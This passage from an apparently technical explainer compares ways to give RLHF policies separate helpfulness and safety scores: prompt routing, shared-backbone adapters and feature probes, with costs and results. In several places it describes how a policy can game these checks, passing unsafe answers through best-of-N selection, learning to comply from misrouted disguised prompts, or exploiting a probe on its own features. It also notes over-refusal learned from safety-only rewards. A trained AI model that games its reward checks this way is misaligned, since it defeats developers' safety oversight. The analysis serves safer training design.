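which is 31% for 8 responses and 95% for 64. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies this kind of selection, in which a program picks the highest-scoring response that passes a learned safety check. Its experiments separate the chance that an unsafe response passes from the chance that it then beats every safe response. The second chance rose as the number of responses increased, and it accounted for most of the increase in unsafe selections. The paper also proves that, under some conditions, choosing an unsafe response becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, even if the safety check's error rate shrinks towards zero.

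#### When a prompt goes to the wrong model

Assigning prompts in advance avoids the threshold, but a wrong label on a prompt can reverse what the policy learns from it. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a harmful prompt, two full answers and six refusals. If the prompt goes to a safety model that gives refusals 1 and full answers 0, the advantage formula from the first section gives the full answers −1.73 and the refusals +0.58. If it goes to a helpfulness model that scores the full answers higher, both signs reverse and the policy learns to comply.

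Each wrongly assigned prompt therefore cancels out one similar prompt that went to the right model. If 5% of harmful prompts go to the helpfulness model at random, 90% of the intended training signal remains. But classifier mistakes aren't random, because classifiers are most likely to miss disguised requests. If every prompt using a certain disguise goes to the helpfulness model, the policy is trained to answer that kind of request.

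The opposite mistake, scoring a harmless request with the safety model, can teach the policy to refuse such requests, because a safety model may score refusals higher even when the request is harmless, as Tanwar and Atanasova's did. The Qwen3Guard developers warn that rewarding only safety, even on harmful prompts, can teach a policy to refuse everything. DeepSeek's setup has some of this risk because no helpfulness model scores the responses to safety prompts.

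The developer can check the assignments before training begins. The running example uses at most 512,000 different prompts, and an 8-billion-parameter classifier could classify them all for about $3. If two classifiers disagreed on 2% of the prompts, an annotator who spent 30 seconds on each disagreement would need about 85 hours, or $770 in wages. That is seven times the cost of running the second model on every response, so checking by hand makes sense only if the developer reuses the prompts in several runs or has much larger reward models.

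Qwen3Guard marks prompts as controversial when they aren't clearly safe or unsafe. Its developers found that labels differ more between safety datasets for prompts than for responses. On the Aegis prompt dataset, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 90.8 when controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 76.3 when they counted as safe. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it scored 68.3 and 80.7, respectively. Instead of counting all controversial prompts one way, a developer could send them to both models. If they made up 5% of the total, this would add about $5.50 to the run.

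### Learned routing

A developer can also train a program to choose the reward model. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) built BayesianRouter, which picks one reward model for each pair of responses. To train it, they had every candidate reward model judge 50,402 labeled pairs. They then trained a language model with 135 million parameters to predict which candidates would judge a given pair correctly.

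The router keeps learning while the policy trains. It estimates how useful each reward model is for each kind of pair and how uncertain each estimate is. For every new pair, it draws a random value from each model's range of plausible estimates and picks the model with the highest value. Models with uncertain estimates therefore still get some use. An earlier method, LASER, chooses one reward model for a whole batch, and Wu and Lu found that its selection algorithm often settled on the same model after a few batches.

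The router experiments used four reward models. The table's first three columns give win rates against the starting policy, and the last two give accuracy on maths problems and general knowledge. The first row uses whichever single reward model did best on each test.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K (maths) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 61.9% | 56.3% | 64.8% | 74.5% | 57.0% |
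| Majority vote | 60.8% | 53.8% | 63.4% | 74.2% | 56.7% |
| LASER | 60.5% | 51.3% | 62.4% | 74.0% | 56.4% |
| BayesianRouter | 63.2% | 58.8% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 57.4% |

BayesianRouter did best on all five tests, but it beat the best single model by only 0.4 to 2.5 points. The largest gain was on MT-Bench, where it amounts to two of the 80 prompts. The router is more clearly useful to a developer who doesn't know in advance which model will be best.

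For the timing test, Wu and Lu used eight reward models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Training with BayesianRouter was much faster than with a majority vote of all eight, and faster than with the slowest model alone. It was slower than with the fastest model alone and slightly slower than with LASER. The reward models took up seven of the eight GPUs, leaving only one for the policy, because routing runs the models less often but all of them still need memory.

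BayesianRouter doesn't directly solve the problem of keeping separate helpfulness and safety scores, because its candidate models all assess overall quality and it returns only one judgement per pair. On safety pairs from RewardBench 2, the version trained only on existing labels was also less accurate than the best single model (96.2% compared with 97.6%).

The way the router learns could even be harmful if it were choosing between a helpfulness model and a safety model. Human labels aren't available during training, so the router credits a reward model when the policy has a low loss on the pair that model labelled. The loss is low when the label matches what the policy already tends to prefer. If the policy tends to answer harmful requests, the router could learn to send those requests to the helpfulness model.

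The first stage would be safer to reuse. A developer could train a small router on prompts labelled as helpfulness or safety and keep it fixed while training the policy. In the running example, a 135-million-parameter router would cost about $2 even if it processed every response. However, it would make the same kinds of mistakes as any other prompt classifier. Wu and Lu also tested their method only with DPO, whereas PPO would need a score for each response.

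### Adapters and heads on one backbone

Two reward models can share most of their weights. LoRA, a common adapter, leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two thin matrices of width 16 together contain about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the original. Adapting every large matrix in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model this way takes about 42 million weights, or 84 MB.

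A developer can therefore keep one 16 GB backbone and two small adapters instead of two full models. This halves the memory but not the computation, since each adapter still needs its own pass. If only the last quarter of the layers have adapters, the developer can run the first three quarters once and the rest twice.

| Arrangement | Weights | Passes per response | Cost of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
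| Two separate models | 32 GB | 2 | $220 |
| Adapters in every layer | 16.2 GB | 2 | $220 |
| Adapters in the last quarter of layers | 16.0 GB | 1.25 | $138 |
| Two heads | 16.0 GB | 1 | $110 |

Sharing more of the model between objectives saves compute but leaves more room for interference. Training heads like those in SMORM also updates the backbone they share, so retraining it for safety can change the helpfulness scores. With separate adapters on a frozen backbone, the developer can replace the safety adapter without changing the helpfulness scores. Limiting adapters to the last layers may reduce accuracy, since the earlier layers can't adjust to either objective.

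*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) was an early test of this kind of sharing. Its method, Hydra-RLHF, gets PPO's policy, reference copy, reward model and critic from one backbone with a language head and a reward head. One adapter turns the backbone into the policy and another turns it into the critic. With both adapters off, the backbone serves as the reference copy and the reward model.

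The table compares this with keeping separate models that also use adapters. The memory and time figures are for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on one 80 GB GPU. The win rates are averaged over comparisons with the other methods in the study.

| Method | Batch size | Memory for models | Seconds per sample | Win rate, 7 billion | Win rate, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 1 | 53.2 GB | 18.75 | 50.7% | 56.6% |
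| One backbone, two adapters | 4 | 15.9 GB | 6.47 | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| One backbone, one adapter | 4 | 14.3 GB | 5.01 | 46.5% | 47.5% |

Sharing the backbone made training almost three times as fast, because the memory it saved left room for larger batches. It improved the results of the 7-billion-parameter model but hurt those of the smaller one, which Santacroce and colleagues suspect didn't have enough capacity for both writing and scoring. Making the policy and critic share an adapter saved another 1.6 GB but gave much worse results at both sizes. These experiments combined writing with scoring, so they don't show how well helpfulness and safety would share a backbone, but they suggest that giving helpfulness and safety separate adapters is worth the small amount of memory.

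More recent work has reduced the memory needed to update shared weights. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward model's features with features the policy has already computed for the same response. After each policy update, the paper's method, R2M, trains only the head and a small module that combines the features. When the policy and reward model each have 8 billion parameters, this module has about 34 million weights. At the 16 bytes per parameter assumed earlier, training it takes about 0.5 GB of memory, compared with 128 GB for the whole reward model.

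With a Llama 3 policy, R2M raised the reward model's accuracy on general comparisons from 72.3% to 78.6% and needed little extra time or memory. The reward model's backbone still has to process every response, so R2M reduces the compute needed to update the reward model but not to score responses. R2M builds its training pairs from the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, without new human labels. If a safety model gave its highest score to a disguised harmful answer, this training would reinforce the mistake. A developer could avoid that by training R2M's small module on new safety labels instead.

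### Probes on features that already exist

Adding another score takes the least compute when it reuses features that another model has already computed. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these features as input and is often just a weighted sum of them. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to judge whether each step is correct as an AI agent works through a task with external tools. One probe uses the policy's features at the end of the step. A second combines the first probe's score with statistics about the policy's attention, which measures how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text.

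The probes took about 0.2 milliseconds per step, compared with about 500 for a call to GPT-4o-mini, and needed no extra pass through any model. At that speed, scoring all 4.096 million responses in the running example would take about 14 minutes, compared with 37 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Training the probes took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, using 1,600 labelled examples for each set of tasks.

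The next table gives the success rates of a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with different rewards.

| Reward | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| Simple probe on the last token's features | 13.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 23.9% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 24.9% | 45.0% |

PAIR did slightly better than the judge, although results on GTA varied by about 4 points between runs. The simple probe did no better than using no step scores. Kim and colleagues found that such probes tend to measure whether a step fits what came before. After an earlier mistake, the probes gave higher scores to steps that continued the mistake than to steps that corrected it. A safety probe might have a similar weakness when a user builds up to a harmful request over several messages.

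Training changes the policy's features, so the policy can also learn to get high scores from a probe that reads them without producing better responses. At learning rates of 1e-6 or higher, the probe's scores reached their maximum within the first 100 steps and stopped providing a useful signal. Kim and colleagues used a rate of 3e-7, which avoided this for 500 steps. The running example has 1,000 steps, so a probe might fail before the end.

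A developer could instead attach the probe to the reference copy, which already processes every response. Its weights stay fixed, so the policy could exploit the probe only by changing the text of the responses. One pass through the reference copy could provide both the usual probabilities and a safety score, without a second reward model. Kim and colleagues didn't try this, and judging whether a tool call is correct is quite different from recognising a dangerous answer.

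To test this idea in the running example, the developer could compute the reference copy's features for all 10,000 safety comparisons for about $2, then fit a probe to those features for almost nothing. The developer could then compare the probe with the 8-billion-parameter safety model on the harmful, ordinary and borderline test sets proposed earlier. Even if the probe matched the larger model on all three, the developer would still need to check it during training, because the policy might find weaknesses that the test sets don't cover.
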